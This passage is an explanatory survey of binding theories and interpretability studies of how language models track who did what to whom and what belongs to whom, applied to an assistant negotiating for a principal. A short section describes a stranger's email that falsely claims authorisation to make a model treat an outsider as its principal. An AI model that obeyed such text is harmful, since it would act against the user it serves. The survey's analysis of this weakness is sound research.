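If role vectors have $N$ entries, at most $N$ of them can be linearly independent, so exact unbinding works for at most $N$ roles. To study what happens beyond that, Smolensky supposed that the role vectors point in random directions and that the network uses the shortcut. Two random directions overlap by about $\sqrt{2/(\pi(N-1))}$ on average. The total size of the intrusions therefore reaches the strength of the correct filler at about

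$$n = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{\pi (N-1)}{2}}$$

bindings, which is 13 for $N = 100$ and 40 for $N = 1{,}000$. The estimate is very conservative, because it adds up the intrusions as if they all pushed in the same direction, when in practice many cancel.

This scheme has no sharp limit on how many parties it can record, but each new one makes every reading slightly worse. Smolensky calls this *graceful saturation*. A design that reserves a separate group of units for each role, like the fields of a form, records everything accurately until the groups run out, and then has to leave something out entirely.

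A tensor product can also fail when every binding in it is correct. Suppose the assistant's second errand is to negotiate with a plumber, Piotr, for another user, Nadia. If it adds both errands into one $T$, the table contains two principals, Maya and Nadia, and two counterparties, Omar and Piotr. It would contain the same bindings if Maya were dealing with Piotr and Nadia with Omar. Smolensky describes this problem for pairs of letters, where storing *ab* with *cd* looks the same as storing *ad* with *cb*. More specific roles, such as "principal in the dealings with Omar", solve it. But these roles are likely to resemble one another, and similar roles are harder to unbind.

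### Circular convolution

Tensor products take up a lot of space. If fillers and roles each have 512 entries, $T$ has 262,144. Using a role–filler pair as the filler of a further role multiplies this by 512 again, to about 134 million. In *Holographic Reduced Representations* (1995), Plate avoided this growth by compressing the table back to the size of the original vectors. His operation, *circular convolution*, adds up the entries of the table along its diagonals:

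$$(r \circledast f)_j = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} r_k f_{j-k},$$

where the subscripts wrap around at $n$. For vectors of length 3, the first entry of the result is $r_0 f_0 + r_1 f_2 + r_2 f_1$.

The network recovers a role's filler, plus some noise, by convolving the result with a rearranged copy of the role vector. If the entries of all vectors are random, with mean zero and variance $1/n$, the noise shrinks as $n$ grows. Other role–filler pairs in the same vector add further noise. An exact inverse usually exists, but Plate found that it tends to amplify the noise, as exact unbinding does when roles are similar.

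The result is good enough to recognise the filler but not to reproduce it, so the network also needs a *clean-up memory*, a separate store of all known items from which it picks the one most similar to the noisy result. Plate tested the scheme with vectors of 512 numbers and the sentence "Mark ate the fish". He built each person's vector from features that all people share plus a part unique to that person. When he read out who had eaten, Mark correctly scored highest at 0.62, followed by John at 0.47 and Paul at 0.41. He calculated that a system with randomly chosen vectors would get this question right with probability at least 0.996 if its memory held three other people, and 0.984 if it held 100.

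Capacity grows roughly in line with the length of the vector. To store $k$ pairs drawn from $m$ known items, with probability $q$ of making any error when recovering them all, the vector needs about

$$n = 4.5\,(k + 0.7)\,\ln\frac{m}{30 q^4}$$

entries. With 1,024 known items and an error probability of one in a thousand, three pairs need about 520 entries and ten pairs about 1,500. Later experiments were less favourable. *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2021) reports that the capacity of the basic scheme did not grow linearly, though an additional projection step restored the linear growth. Across the related schemes in the comparison, errors increased slowly up to the capacity and then rapidly.

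### Binding by synchronous firing

*From simple associations to systematic reasoning* (Shastri and Ajjanagadde, 1990) proposes a network that uses timing instead of multiplication. Its units fire in a repeating cycle, and the unit for a person fires at the same moment as the unit for each role that person has. The units for Maya and "principal" might fire in the first slot of each cycle, and those for Omar and "counterparty" in the second. If Maya is also the payer, the unit for "payer" fires in the first slot too.

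The number of slots limits how many people the network can keep apart. Shastri and Ajjanagadde took a cycle of about 10 milliseconds and a pulse of about 1 millisecond as biologically plausible, which allows ten slots at most. They put the practical limit at about seven people because real neurons don't keep perfect time, and they expected serious interference as the number approached ten. They considered this limit realistic because people also struggle to keep more than about seven things in mind.

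The limit does not apply to bindings, because one person can have any number of roles without using another slot. In a convolution, by contrast, every additional pair adds noise, even if it involves someone already present.

A standard language model has no firing times, so it can't use this scheme literally. But it could do something equivalent by attaching the same label to a person and to everything that belongs to that person. The difficulty might then also depend more on the number of people than on the number of facts about them.

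### What the schemes predict for delegation

The five predictions below describe patterns that should appear in a language model's mistakes if it relies on something like these schemes. They follow from the theory and are not findings about language models. A model might use none of these schemes. It also keeps a separate vector for every token and can use attention to look back at the text, so it doesn't have to compress a whole conversation into one vector.

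### Prediction 1: errors are swaps

When an assistant gets a role wrong, we should expect it to usually pick someone else from the same conversation rather than a random person. Tensor products read with the shortcut imply this, because the vector that intrudes on the principal role is Omar's. Synchrony also implies it, because the model confuses two people if their slots overlap. Exact unbinding doesn't imply it, because the remaining noise isn't biased toward anyone.

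When the roles are dissimilar, though, reading the principal role from a vector built with circular convolution turns Omar's contribution into noise that no longer resembles him, so the clean-up memory may pick anyone who resembles the right person. In Plate's example, the closest matches after Mark were John and Paul, neither of whom appears in the sentence.

A swap is more dangerous than a random error. If the assistant sends Maya's price limit to Omar, he can use it against her, whereas a message sent to a name unrelated to the errand will probably bounce or confuse its recipient.

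A test of this prediction must include people or things from outside the conversation among the possible answers. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) ran such a test with human volunteers, who saw lists of two to eight words and then picked the word from a given position. On many trials the options included both other words from the list and new words. Longer lists led to more errors, and nearly all of the increase came from choosing another word on the list.

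*Legible Failures* (2026) describes a comparable test for language models. Each prompt pairs eight entities with eight obligations and then, after 64 random tokens, asks for the obligation of one entity. The model's answer is whichever of 25 possible obligations it rates highest. Seven of the 24 wrong answers are obligations that the prompt pairs with other entities, and choosing one of these is a swap error. If the model chose at random among the wrong answers, 29 percent of its errors would be swaps. A share close to 100 percent would support the prediction, and a share close to 29 percent would refute it. But a model that remembered the eight obligations and ignored the pairing would also make only swap errors. It would be right one time in eight (12.5 percent), so the test is informative about binding only if accuracy is clearly higher than that.

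*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) shows what such errors look like in office work. The agents always chose the correct tool, but they sometimes emailed the wrong Alex or rescheduled an internal meeting about a launch instead of the launch itself. This fits the prediction only loosely, because the tests deliberately included entities that were easy to confuse. In some tasks the request itself was ambiguous, for example when it referred to an old launch plan and there were several, and no method of binding would help with that.

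### Prediction 2: similar roles are confused more

Tensor products imply this most directly, as the table of error rates shows. Convolution also implies it, because similar vectors remain similar after convolution. Synchrony does not, because two roles with very similar meanings can still fire in different slots.

Maya and Leo should be harder to keep apart than Maya and the stranger, because the principal and the beneficiary want roughly the same outcome, so their role vectors probably overlap more.

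Roles should also be easier to confuse when similar people fill them. In Plate's simulation of "John saw Mark", a query for John's role gave a score of 0.66 for the one who sees and 0.45 for the one who is seen, because Mark is also a person. With "John saw the fish", the role of the one who is seen was no longer among the top three answers. So an assistant that deals with Leo's two daughters may confuse them with each other more often than it confuses either with the clinic.

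An experimenter could use probes to measure the overlap between pairs of roles in one set of conversations, and count swap errors in another. Each person should appear in every role, to separate the two kinds of similarity. If pairs with high overlap produced no more swaps than other pairs, either the prediction would be wrong or the probes would have missed the vectors the model uses.

### Prediction 3: errors grow with the number of parties

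All three schemes imply this, but they predict different curves. With tensor products read by the shortcut, accuracy should decline gradually. With convolution, it should fall slowly at first and then steeply near capacity. With synchrony, it should stay high up to about seven people and then drop sharply.

A tensor product quickly uses up the numbers in an activation. An activation of 4,096 numbers could hold a table of 64 by 64, so each role vector would have only 64 entries. By Smolensky's conservative formula, the intrusions would be as strong as the correct signal at about 11 bindings, and an errand involving four people with three permissions each already needs 12.

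The same example can help to distinguish the schemes. Synchrony implies that tracking four people with three permissions each is easy and tracking twelve people with one each is not. Convolution implies that the first case is no easier than the second, and perhaps slightly harder, because storing the same vector in several pairs raises the error rate.

A fall in accuracy is not enough to confirm the prediction, since guessing also becomes less successful when there are more people to choose from. Oberauer separates the two effects with the formula

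$$P(\text{correct}) = P_b + (1 - P_b)\left[\frac{P_i}{L} + \frac{1 - P_i}{R}\right].$$

Here $P_b$ is the probability of remembering the binding, and $P_i$ is the probability of remembering which items were present when the binding is lost. $L$ is the number of answer options that were present, and $R$ is the total number of options. Suppose a model knows the binding 80 percent of the time and otherwise guesses among the people in the conversation. It will be right 90 percent of the time with two people and 82.5 percent with eight, although its binding is no worse with eight. In Oberauer's volunteers, $P_b$ fell as the lists grew longer, while $P_i$ did not clearly decline.

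To refute the prediction for a model, an experimenter would have to show that $P_b$ stays level as people are added. The experimenter should pad the texts that have fewer people with irrelevant sentences, so that all the texts are the same length, because long texts might cause errors on their own.

### Prediction 4: a typical filler takes over a weakly marked role

If a conversation doesn't make clear who has a role, the assistant should tend to assign the role to whoever usually has it. Multiplying vectors doesn't produce this tendency, but a clean-up memory can. Plate describes one that stores typical role–filler pairs and uses them to find the role that best suits a filler. In another version, the memory multiplies the strength of each candidate in the input by a stored value, such as a probability.

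Suppose an assistant works for Omar's clinic and negotiates with Maya, a customer, but most assistants in its training data worked for the customer. Its stored values for "the assistant's principal" might be 0.9 for a customer and 0.1 for a clinic. If the conversation supports Omar as the principal with a strength of 0.6 and Maya with 0.3, multiplying by the stored values gives 0.06 for Omar and 0.27 for Maya, so the assistant takes Maya's side. If the conversation marks the roles more clearly, with strengths of 0.95 for Omar and 0.05 for Maya, the products are 0.095 and 0.045, and the assistant takes Omar's side.

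Writing style could have the same effect. If the memory has stored how principals usually write, a stranger's email in a brisk, instructing tone will resemble a principal's message. The model is probably most likely to put the stranger in the principal's role when nothing else in the input clearly shows where the email came from.

A single plausible mistake proves little. When Plate asked his system for the object of "John ate", which has none, the best match was "food", with a score of only 0.07. Plate says this was a coincidence, though it looks like a sensible guess. A proper test would vary how typical the arrangement of roles is and how clearly the text marks it. Most mistakes should replace an atypical arrangement with a typical one, and mistakes should become rarer as the marking gets clearer. If mistakes in the opposite direction were equally common, the prediction would be wrong.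 If mistakes persisted however clear the marking was, the problem might be a ranking failure rather than a tracking failure.

### Prediction 5: nested roles fail before flat ones

Maya authorises the assistant, and the assistant authorises a booking program. To work out whom the program ultimately acts for, a model has to identify the program's principal, the assistant, and then the assistant's principal, Maya. The model should start to fail at this two-step lookup before it fails at a direct question about the assistant's principal.

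The clearest evidence from simulation is for convolution. Plate stored "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" with "Mark ate the fish" as one part of it. When he read out who ate in a single step, Mark scored 0.27 and Paul 0.23. When the shorter sentence stood alone, Mark scored 0.62 and John 0.47. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) likewise argues that accumulating noise limits how deep such structures can go in practice, and proposes a binding operation with an exact inverse instead.

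Convolution has a further problem with nesting because the order of its inputs doesn't matter. If the model uses the same general role vectors at both levels, it has the same cue for the principal's counterparty (Omar) and the counterparty's principal (the clinic that employs him), since $r_P \circledast r_C = r_C \circledast r_P$. More specific role vectors greatly reduce this ambiguity, and some variants of convolution depend on order.

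Tensor products keep the two apart but need more dimensions. In an activation of 4,096 numbers, a flat structure can use vectors of 64 entries, because $64^2 = 4{,}096$. One level of nesting reduces them to 16 entries, because $16^3 = 4{,}096$, and shorter vectors make it harder to keep the roles at each level distinct.

The basic synchrony network can't hold two temporary facts about the same relation at once. If Maya authorises the assistant and the assistant authorises the program, the authoriser and authorised roles must each fire in two slots. The firing pattern then doesn't show whether Maya authorised the assistant or the program. Shastri and Ajjanagadde outline an extension that allows several facts about the same relation.

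A fair test would compare nested and flat arrangements with the same number of parties and facts, and would account for the extra step that nesting adds. If a model is right about each link in a chain 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get two links right 81 percent of the time. Only accuracy below that level would point to a problem specific to nesting, and accuracy at or above it would be evidence against one.

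Plate's simulation also suggests a remedy. When he retrieved the inner sentence and cleaned it up before reading out who ate, the answer was as reliable as from the short sentence alone. An assistant might similarly benefit from writing down who its immediate principal is before working out who authorised that principal. If this made no difference to its accuracy, accumulated noise would be a less likely explanation for its errors.

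## Whether language models encode who did what to whom

The simplest test of role binding is a single sentence, such as "The doctor helped the lawyer". Linguists call the participant who performs an action, here the doctor, the *agent* and the one who undergoes it the *patient*. (An agent in this sense need not be an AI system, and a patient need not be ill.)

Two groups have looked for these roles in language models' activations, and their conclusions seem to conflict. McCoy and colleagues found that the activations have the structure of a tensor product, Smolensky's scheme for multiplying each filler by its role. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, found that the activations reflect a sentence's syntax much more than who acted on whom.

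### Replacing activations with a formula

McCoy and colleagues first choose the fillers and roles that an activation might contain, for example "doctor" as subject, "helped" as verb and "lawyer" as object. They then train a formula that can only produce tensor products, passed through a linear transformation, to match the model's real activations as closely as possible. Training finds a vector for each word, a vector for each role, and the transformation. Finally, they replace the real activation with the formula's output and check whether the behaviour that depends on that activation stays the same.

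This substitution can easily fail. One trial used a small network that reversed lists of letters. The network still gave the right answer at least 99.98 percent of the time when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list. The substitution worked badly when the role was the position counted from the left only, or when all letters had the same role. A scheme with 729 roles, based on each letter's neighbours, also did worse than the two-ended scheme with 21, so success doesn't simply come from having more numbers to adjust.

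McCoy and colleagues then applied the method to seven language models: GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-14b, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma-3-27b. They studied the activation at the full stop, the first position at which a left-to-right model has seen the whole sentence. For each model, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that activation alone. The decoders made no mistakes on sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", which were built from 80 occupations and 16 verbs. They also made none when given the formula's output in place of the activation.

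This perfect score is weaker evidence that the model encodes agents and patients than it seems, because in all these sentences the subject comes first and is also the agent. A record of word order would do just as well as a record of roles. Sentences with passives and subordinate clauses can distinguish the two, and for those, roles based on linear position fitted much better than roles based on syntax. The representation at the full stop therefore seems to encode mainly word order, and some later step has to work out who did what.

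The results on complex sentences also showed that the structure is imperfect. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder reconstructed 71 percent of these sentences from the real activations but 96 percent from the formula's output, although it had not been trained on the formula's output. McCoy and colleagues infer that the activations contain a noisy version of the structure and that the formula removes the noise.

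Zhang and McCoy measured how closely the formula matches the activations for sentences like "the actor will see the chef". It accounted for over 90 percent of the variance in three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and over 60 percent in three language models. The figure for language models may be lower because they were not trained to summarise a sentence at its full stop. Zhang and McCoy also built probes for the subject, verb and object directly from the fitted formula, and these performed about as well as probes trained in the usual way. The variance figures do not measure binding alone, because much of the difference between such sentences lies in which occupations they mention.

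### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

The decoder was a new network, so its success doesn't show that the language models themselves use the structure. McCoy and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS, an openly available OpenAI model, uses it in six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting what code returns, and turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. They replaced the activations for every part of the input that varied between examples, at all 25 layers, and let the model write its answer. With roles designed for each task, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

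The passive task is the most relevant here. To turn "The swimmer who the polite politician advised avoided the accountant" into a passive sentence, the model has to represent that the swimmer did the avoiding, even though "politician" is closer to the verb. Accuracy on this task was about 94 percent before the substitution and nearly the same after it.

The formula also lets an experimenter change one binding without changing the others. For the input "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the experimenter subtracts the product for "clever" as an adjective of the subject and adds the product for "clever" as an adjective of the object. The model should then continue as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In the tense task, moving an adjective from one noun to the other succeeded 98 percent of the time. Moving a relative clause succeeded 96 percent of the time, even though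 a verb then had to change from singular to plural. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit, covering all six tasks, was 90.3 percent.

These edits show that the bindings affect what the model does. They also make it less likely that GPT-OSS tracks only word order. In the passive and tense tasks, edits that followed sentence structure worked well, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed.

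Editing the activations at a single word was almost enough to replace it with another word. When the experimenters tried to change a word's role the same way, accuracy fell substantially, so information about structure must be spread over many positions. If the same holds for people in a conversation, an intervention that turns Omar from counterparty into principal would have to change far more than the activations at his name.

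McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the models combine words and roles systematically or have a separate code for each combination, like the lookup table that Goodale and Mascarenhas describe. They withheld certain word-role pairs when they fitted the formula, so the fitting data might include "scientist" in many sentences but never as the subject. If the model had an unrelated code for scientist-as-subject, the formula could not predict it. With $n$ withheld pairs in one example, it could at best assign the leftover words to the leftover roles at random, which is right with probability $1/n!$, or 17 percent for three pairs. The formula did clearly better than this for sentences in all seven models, and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic.

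This is good evidence against a lookup table, but it concerns representation, not behaviour. Only the formula's training data had gaps, so the language models' training data presumably included "scientist" as a subject many times. McCoy and colleagues point out that a network could learn well-structured vectors for familiar combinations and still fail on new ones. In earlier experiments, networks whose training data included "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it became the object.

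The method also doesn't identify the binding scheme. Circular convolution and the other well-known schemes in this family are all special cases of a linearly transformed tensor product, so the formula would fit any of them. Tensor products and convolution should differ in how errors grow with the number of parties, but these results don't test that.

### Opposite meanings, similar activations

Denning and colleagues asked whether learning to predict words is enough for a model to represent who did what to whom. They studied BERT and GPT-2 Small, each with just over 100 million parameters, and Llama 2 and Persimmon, with 7 and 8 billion. None had further training on human preferences. The researchers wrote four variants of each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author." They then measured how similar each variant's activation was to the original's, using the cosine of the angle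 between the two vectors. Separately, 120 students rated how similar pairs of sentences were on a scale from 1 to 100.

| Compared with "The lawyer saved the author" | Same roles? | Rank in all four models | Rank among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | No | 1 | Joint last |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Yes | 2 | Joint first |
| The attorney rescued the writer | Yes | 3 | Joint first |
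| The attorney was rescued by the writer | No | 4 | Joint last |

In every model, reversing the roles changed the activation less than putting the sentence into the passive, although only the reversal changes the meaning. People judged the passive to be closer to the original than the reversed sentence was. Vocabulary may explain part of the models' pattern, since the reversed sentence has the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by". The third row also suggests this, because the models represented a near-synonymous sentence with the right roles as less similar to the original than a reversed one with the same words.

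A second experiment tested whether role information might be encoded in only a small part of the activation. Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". They trained linear classifiers to judge whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver, then tested them on two constructions left out of training. Most classifiers scored below 60 percent, where chance is 50 percent. The best, at one layer of GPT-2, averaged about 63 percent, but its accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5 percent depending on which constructions were left out.

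Denning and colleagues got better results in BERT when they used the attention weights between the main words of each sentence instead of the activations. With the weights from one *attention head*, a unit that computes its own attention weights, the classifier reached 79 percent. In this head, the verb attended more to the giver than to the receiver in most constructions, whichever came first. For comparison, about 70 percent of the human volunteers rated the pair with matching roles as more similar. The researchers ran this analysis only in BERT because it requires words to attend to both earlier and later words, which the other three models don't allow.

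### How both results can be right

An activation can contain usable information that has little effect on its overall similarity to other activations. Suppose an activation has three numbers: 5 for the words, 3 or −3 for active or passive, and 1 or −1 for which of two people acted. The original sentence is $(5, 3, 1)$, its passive is $(5, -3, 1)$ and its reversal is $(5, 3, -1)$. The cosine between the original and the passive is $17/35$, or 0.49, and between the original and the reversal it is $33/35$, or 0.94. The reversal is nearly identical to the original by this measure, yet anyone who reads the third number knows who acted. Later layers of a model can likewise give great weight to a small component.

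The two groups' findings also agree more than their headlines suggest. For models other than BERT, Denning and colleagues used the activation at the full stop, which McCoy and colleagues found mainly records word order. Such an activation should change a lot when a sentence becomes passive. The strongest evidence that roles guide behaviour comes from the edits to GPT-OSS, which changed the activations of the words themselves.

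The toy example doesn't explain the low classifier scores, because a classifier can pick out a component however small it is. But judging whether two sentences match is harder than reading the agent from one. If the third number is 1 or −1, the difference between two sentences is 0 when they match and either 2 or −2 when they don't. A linear classifier has a single threshold, so it can't separate 0 from both 2 and −2. This can't fully explain the scores, since one was 99.5 percent, but it makes the low ones weak evidence that the information is absent.

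In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether language models encode who did what to whom. They wrote sentences about three pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse, and varied who acted, who was mentioned first and the grammatical construction, so that word order alone could not reveal who acted. In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, a linear probe at the end of the sentence identified the role correctly in 97.5 to 98.9 percent of cases.

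However, the probe did not carry over to new people. When trained on two pairs and tested on the third, it scored 28 percent, well below chance. With a tensor product, we would expect poor transfer, because the contribution of doctor-as-agent depends on the vector for "doctor", and a probe trained to read it may not respond to driver-as-agent. (McCoy and colleagues' formula could handle new combinations because it already had a vector for each word.) But a tensor product would not explain a score so far below chance, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to their probing set-up. At the person's own noun, transfer was better but still weak (59 to 64 percent). These results suggest that a model can represent a doctor as the agent without having one simple "agent" signal that works for everybody.

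Language models learn some information about who did what to whom from word prediction alone. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small models on Wikipedia, then froze their layers and trained only the word vectors and a simple readout to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?". The largest model, with 57 million parameters outside its word vectors, scored 44.7 for overlap with the correct answer. An untrained network with the same readout scored 26.1, and a fully retrained one scored 65.8. Removing the neurons most associated with agents made the two smaller models perform worse but the two larger ones perform better, which suggests that bigger models rely less on a few specialised neurons.

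### When a model finds the agent but doesn't use it

A model may represent the roles correctly and still make little use of them. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024) compared phrases such as "which customer the waitress served" and "which waitress the customer served". Since waitresses usually do the serving, a model that uses the roles should give "served" a lower probability in the second phrase. GPT-2 Small showed no such difference over 120 pairs of sentences. Larger versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa did show a difference, but it was smaller than when the researchers replaced one of the people with somebody implausible.

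Yet GPT-2 Small did distinguish the two people's roles. In the attention head that best tracked subjects, 53 percent of the verb's attention went to the subject and about 19 percent to the object, even when the roles were reversed. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model identifies the roles but uses them poorly when judging whether the verb fits. People's brains show a similar delay, since the first electrical response to "served" is about the same in both phrases. The result is a poor guide to current assistants because the models tested all date from 2018 or 2019 and have under a billion parameters, and the larger ones generally did better.

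Newer models answer direct questions about roles fairly well, but accuracy varies. Dawlah and colleagues tested three models on questions such as "Who treated someone?", and the models were right 79, 88 and 99 percent of the time. Unfamiliar verbs are harder for models. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people who encountered the invented verb "blorked" were about equally accurate on active and passive test sentences, whereas language models were reliably worse on the passive ones.

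*On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis* (Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin, 2025) tested models using the linguist David Dowty's finer-grained view of roles, in which being an agent is a matter of degree. A typical agent starts the event, acts deliberately and is aware of what happens, while a typical patient is changed by it. The models had to label the roles in sentences and judge these properties. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, labelled 87 percent of roles correctly on a set of 1,054 examples. The best model with 3 to 8 billion parameters labelled 64 percent correctly, even with extra information about the properties. Guessing would give 37 percent.

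GPT-4o's answers were also consistent with one another. On a larger set, it gave the agent label to 90.5 percent of the participants that it judged to have started an event. Half of the patients it failed to recognise were the subjects of their sentences. For example, in "They would break, the wine would spill out", where "they" are wineskins, it labelled the wineskins as the agent of the breaking. A preference for typical fillers would produce this kind of error, because subjects are usually agents.

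### No verb marks the principal

Some facts about permissions are about who did what to whom. In "Maya authorised Omar to change the schedule", Maya is the agent and Omar is the patient, and the evidence gives good reason to expect a capable current model to represent these roles correctly within that sentence. Tests should still include passive versions, such as "Omar was authorised by Maya", because passives caused problems in several of the experiments.

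The agent and patient roles in a single sentence don't determine who a model's principal is. In "The care coordinator has instructed you to send the medication list", the coordinator is the agent of "instructed". A model can represent this perfectly and still need to work out that the coordinator has no authority over it. In "The clinic rejected Maya", Maya is the patient, meaning the one acted on, but she is still the principal. A model that relied on grammar would tend to treat whoever gives orders in the text as a principal.

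Encoding roles correctly can even help a deceiver. If the stranger writes in the email, "Maya has authorised me to collect the list", a model that identifies every role correctly will clearly represent a false claim. The model also needs to register that the sentence came from the stranger and connect it with what Maya wrote several messages earlier, which requires binding across sentences.

Dowty's idea may also apply to social roles. A typical principal gives the assistant its task, pays for the result and can cancel the task. Maya does all three, whereas the stranger only issues an instruction. If a model represents a principal as a similar cluster of properties, its mistakes should depend on how many of those properties an outsider has. An experimenter could test this by varying the properties one at a time.

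McCoy and colleagues' method could test whether a model encodes the role of principal at all. They chose roles that a program can read off the text, such as subject or second item in a list, but the method allows others. An experimenter could write negotiations in which the assistant works for the first person mentioned half the time and the second person the other half. She would fit one formula using the roles "first mentioned" and "second mentioned" and another using "principal" and "counterparty", then replace the model's activations with each formula's output and see whether the model still bargains for the right side. If only the second formula preserved the model's behaviour, she could try the equivalent of the "clever" edit, changing Maya's role from principal to counterparty in the activations while leaving the text unchanged.

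## How language models retrieve what belongs to whom

If a language model reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and then "Who loves pie?", it will usually answer "Ann". To do this, it must have recorded that Ann goes with pie and then retrieve that record to answer the question. Maya's assistant faces the same task when it needs to find her price limit in a conversation that contains several people's prices. Since 2023, researchers have worked out much of how models do this, mostly by copying activations from one text into another and checking how the model's answer changes.

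### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model attaches matching labels, which they called *binding IDs*, to things that belong together. In a text about where people live, the activation at the $k$-th person's name would be the sum of a vector for the name and a vector for label $k$. The activation at that person's country would have the same form:

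$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(e_k) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(a_k) + b_A(k).$$

To answer a question about Alice, the model would look for the country whose label matches hers. Adding labels doesn't lose the pairing here, because each token keeps its own sum. The scheme resembles binding by synchronous firing, but uses labels instead of time slots.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30b with texts about two people and two countries. They estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over 500 samples. Adding this difference to one country's activation and subtracting it from the other's should swap the labels without changing the countries. The table shows how often the model then answered correctly according to the text.

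| Labels exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the people | 0% | 1% |
| Between both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging one set of labels induced a swap error, in which the model gave each person the other's country. Exchanging both sets restored the right answers, so the intervention had not simply damaged the model. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

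When the experimenters moved the two labels close together, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, which is chance. Labels taken from texts about coloured shapes also worked on texts about three people and their countries, giving 71 percent accuracy where chance is 33 percent. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a method other than binding IDs.

### Order of mention

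Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the order of mention largely distinguishes one label from another. Their texts listed seven objects in seven boxes, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the boxes lay along one direction in their order of mention.

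Dai and colleagues then pushed the activation for Box Z along this direction. After one step, the model's output for the box was the stone, and after two steps, the map. A third step still gave the map, and a fourth skipped the next item on the list, the coat, and gave the string. Dai and colleagues attribute this to each order number covering a range of values, so a step can stay within a range or jump over one.

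The label seems to reflect order of mention, something like "second pair", rather than a position in the text such as "eleventh word". When Feng and Steinhardt changed the positions that the model assigned to the stored activations, its answers barely changed.

A model that relied only on order would store a permission as belonging to the third person on the list, rather than to Maya. This would work as long as the model could distinguish the third position from the fourth.

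### Three ways to find Ann

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 groups, such as 20 people and what each loves. They concluded that models combine three mechanisms.

The *positional* mechanism uses order. To answer "Who loves pie?", the model locates pie in the second clause and takes the name from the second clause.

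The *lexical* mechanism uses the word in the question as a key. For "What does Ann love?", the model finds the food stored together with "Ann". This can't work for "Who loves pie?", because a model can attend only to earlier text. When the model processes "Ann", it has not yet read "pie", so it can't store "pie" there.

The *reflexive* mechanism gets around this with a pointer. The model creates a pointer to "Ann" at that name and copies it to "pie". When "pie" appears again in the question, the model copies the pointer there from the earlier "pie". At the last token of the question, the model follows the pointer back to "Ann".

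In ordinary text all three mechanisms give the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore designed pairs of texts for which the mechanisms give different answers. In the original text of one pair, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second text, called the counterfactual, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the counterfactual into the run on the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer.

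| If the copied activation works through | It carries | The model should now answer |
|---|---|---|
| The positional mechanism | "second clause" | jam |
| The lexical mechanism | "Ann" | ale |
| The reflexive mechanism | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of them | nothing relevant | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because the copied activation could contain either a pointer to the answer or the answer itself. To find out which, the experimenters replaced the pie in the counterfactual with cod, which the original text never mentions. If the activation had already contained the answer, the model should have answered "cod", but it didn't. It did answer "cod" when they copied the activation from one layer later. So the activation at the earlier layer held a pointer, which had nothing to refer to in a text without cod.

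Blocking attention gave further evidence that the mechanisms differ. When the experimenters stopped the question word from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after that, accuracy on questions that depend on the reflexive pointer fell to 6 percent. For questions that depend on the lexical key, they stopped the question word from attending to any of the listed entities, and accuracy was still 90 percent. The lexical key is the question word itself, so the model doesn't have to fetch anything to use it.

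With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the model's answer when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for many of the others. The remaining answers matched none of the three exactly but clustered around the group that the positional mechanism pointed to.

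The 20 percent figure comes from interventions that force the mechanisms to indicate different answers, so it is not a success rate. When the experimenters made position indicate the same answer as the lexical key or the reflexive pointer, the model consistently gave that answer.

### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the results in a formula that gives every group $i$ in the list a score:

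$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

The groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to are $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so nearby groups also get some of the score. Its width is

$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma,$$

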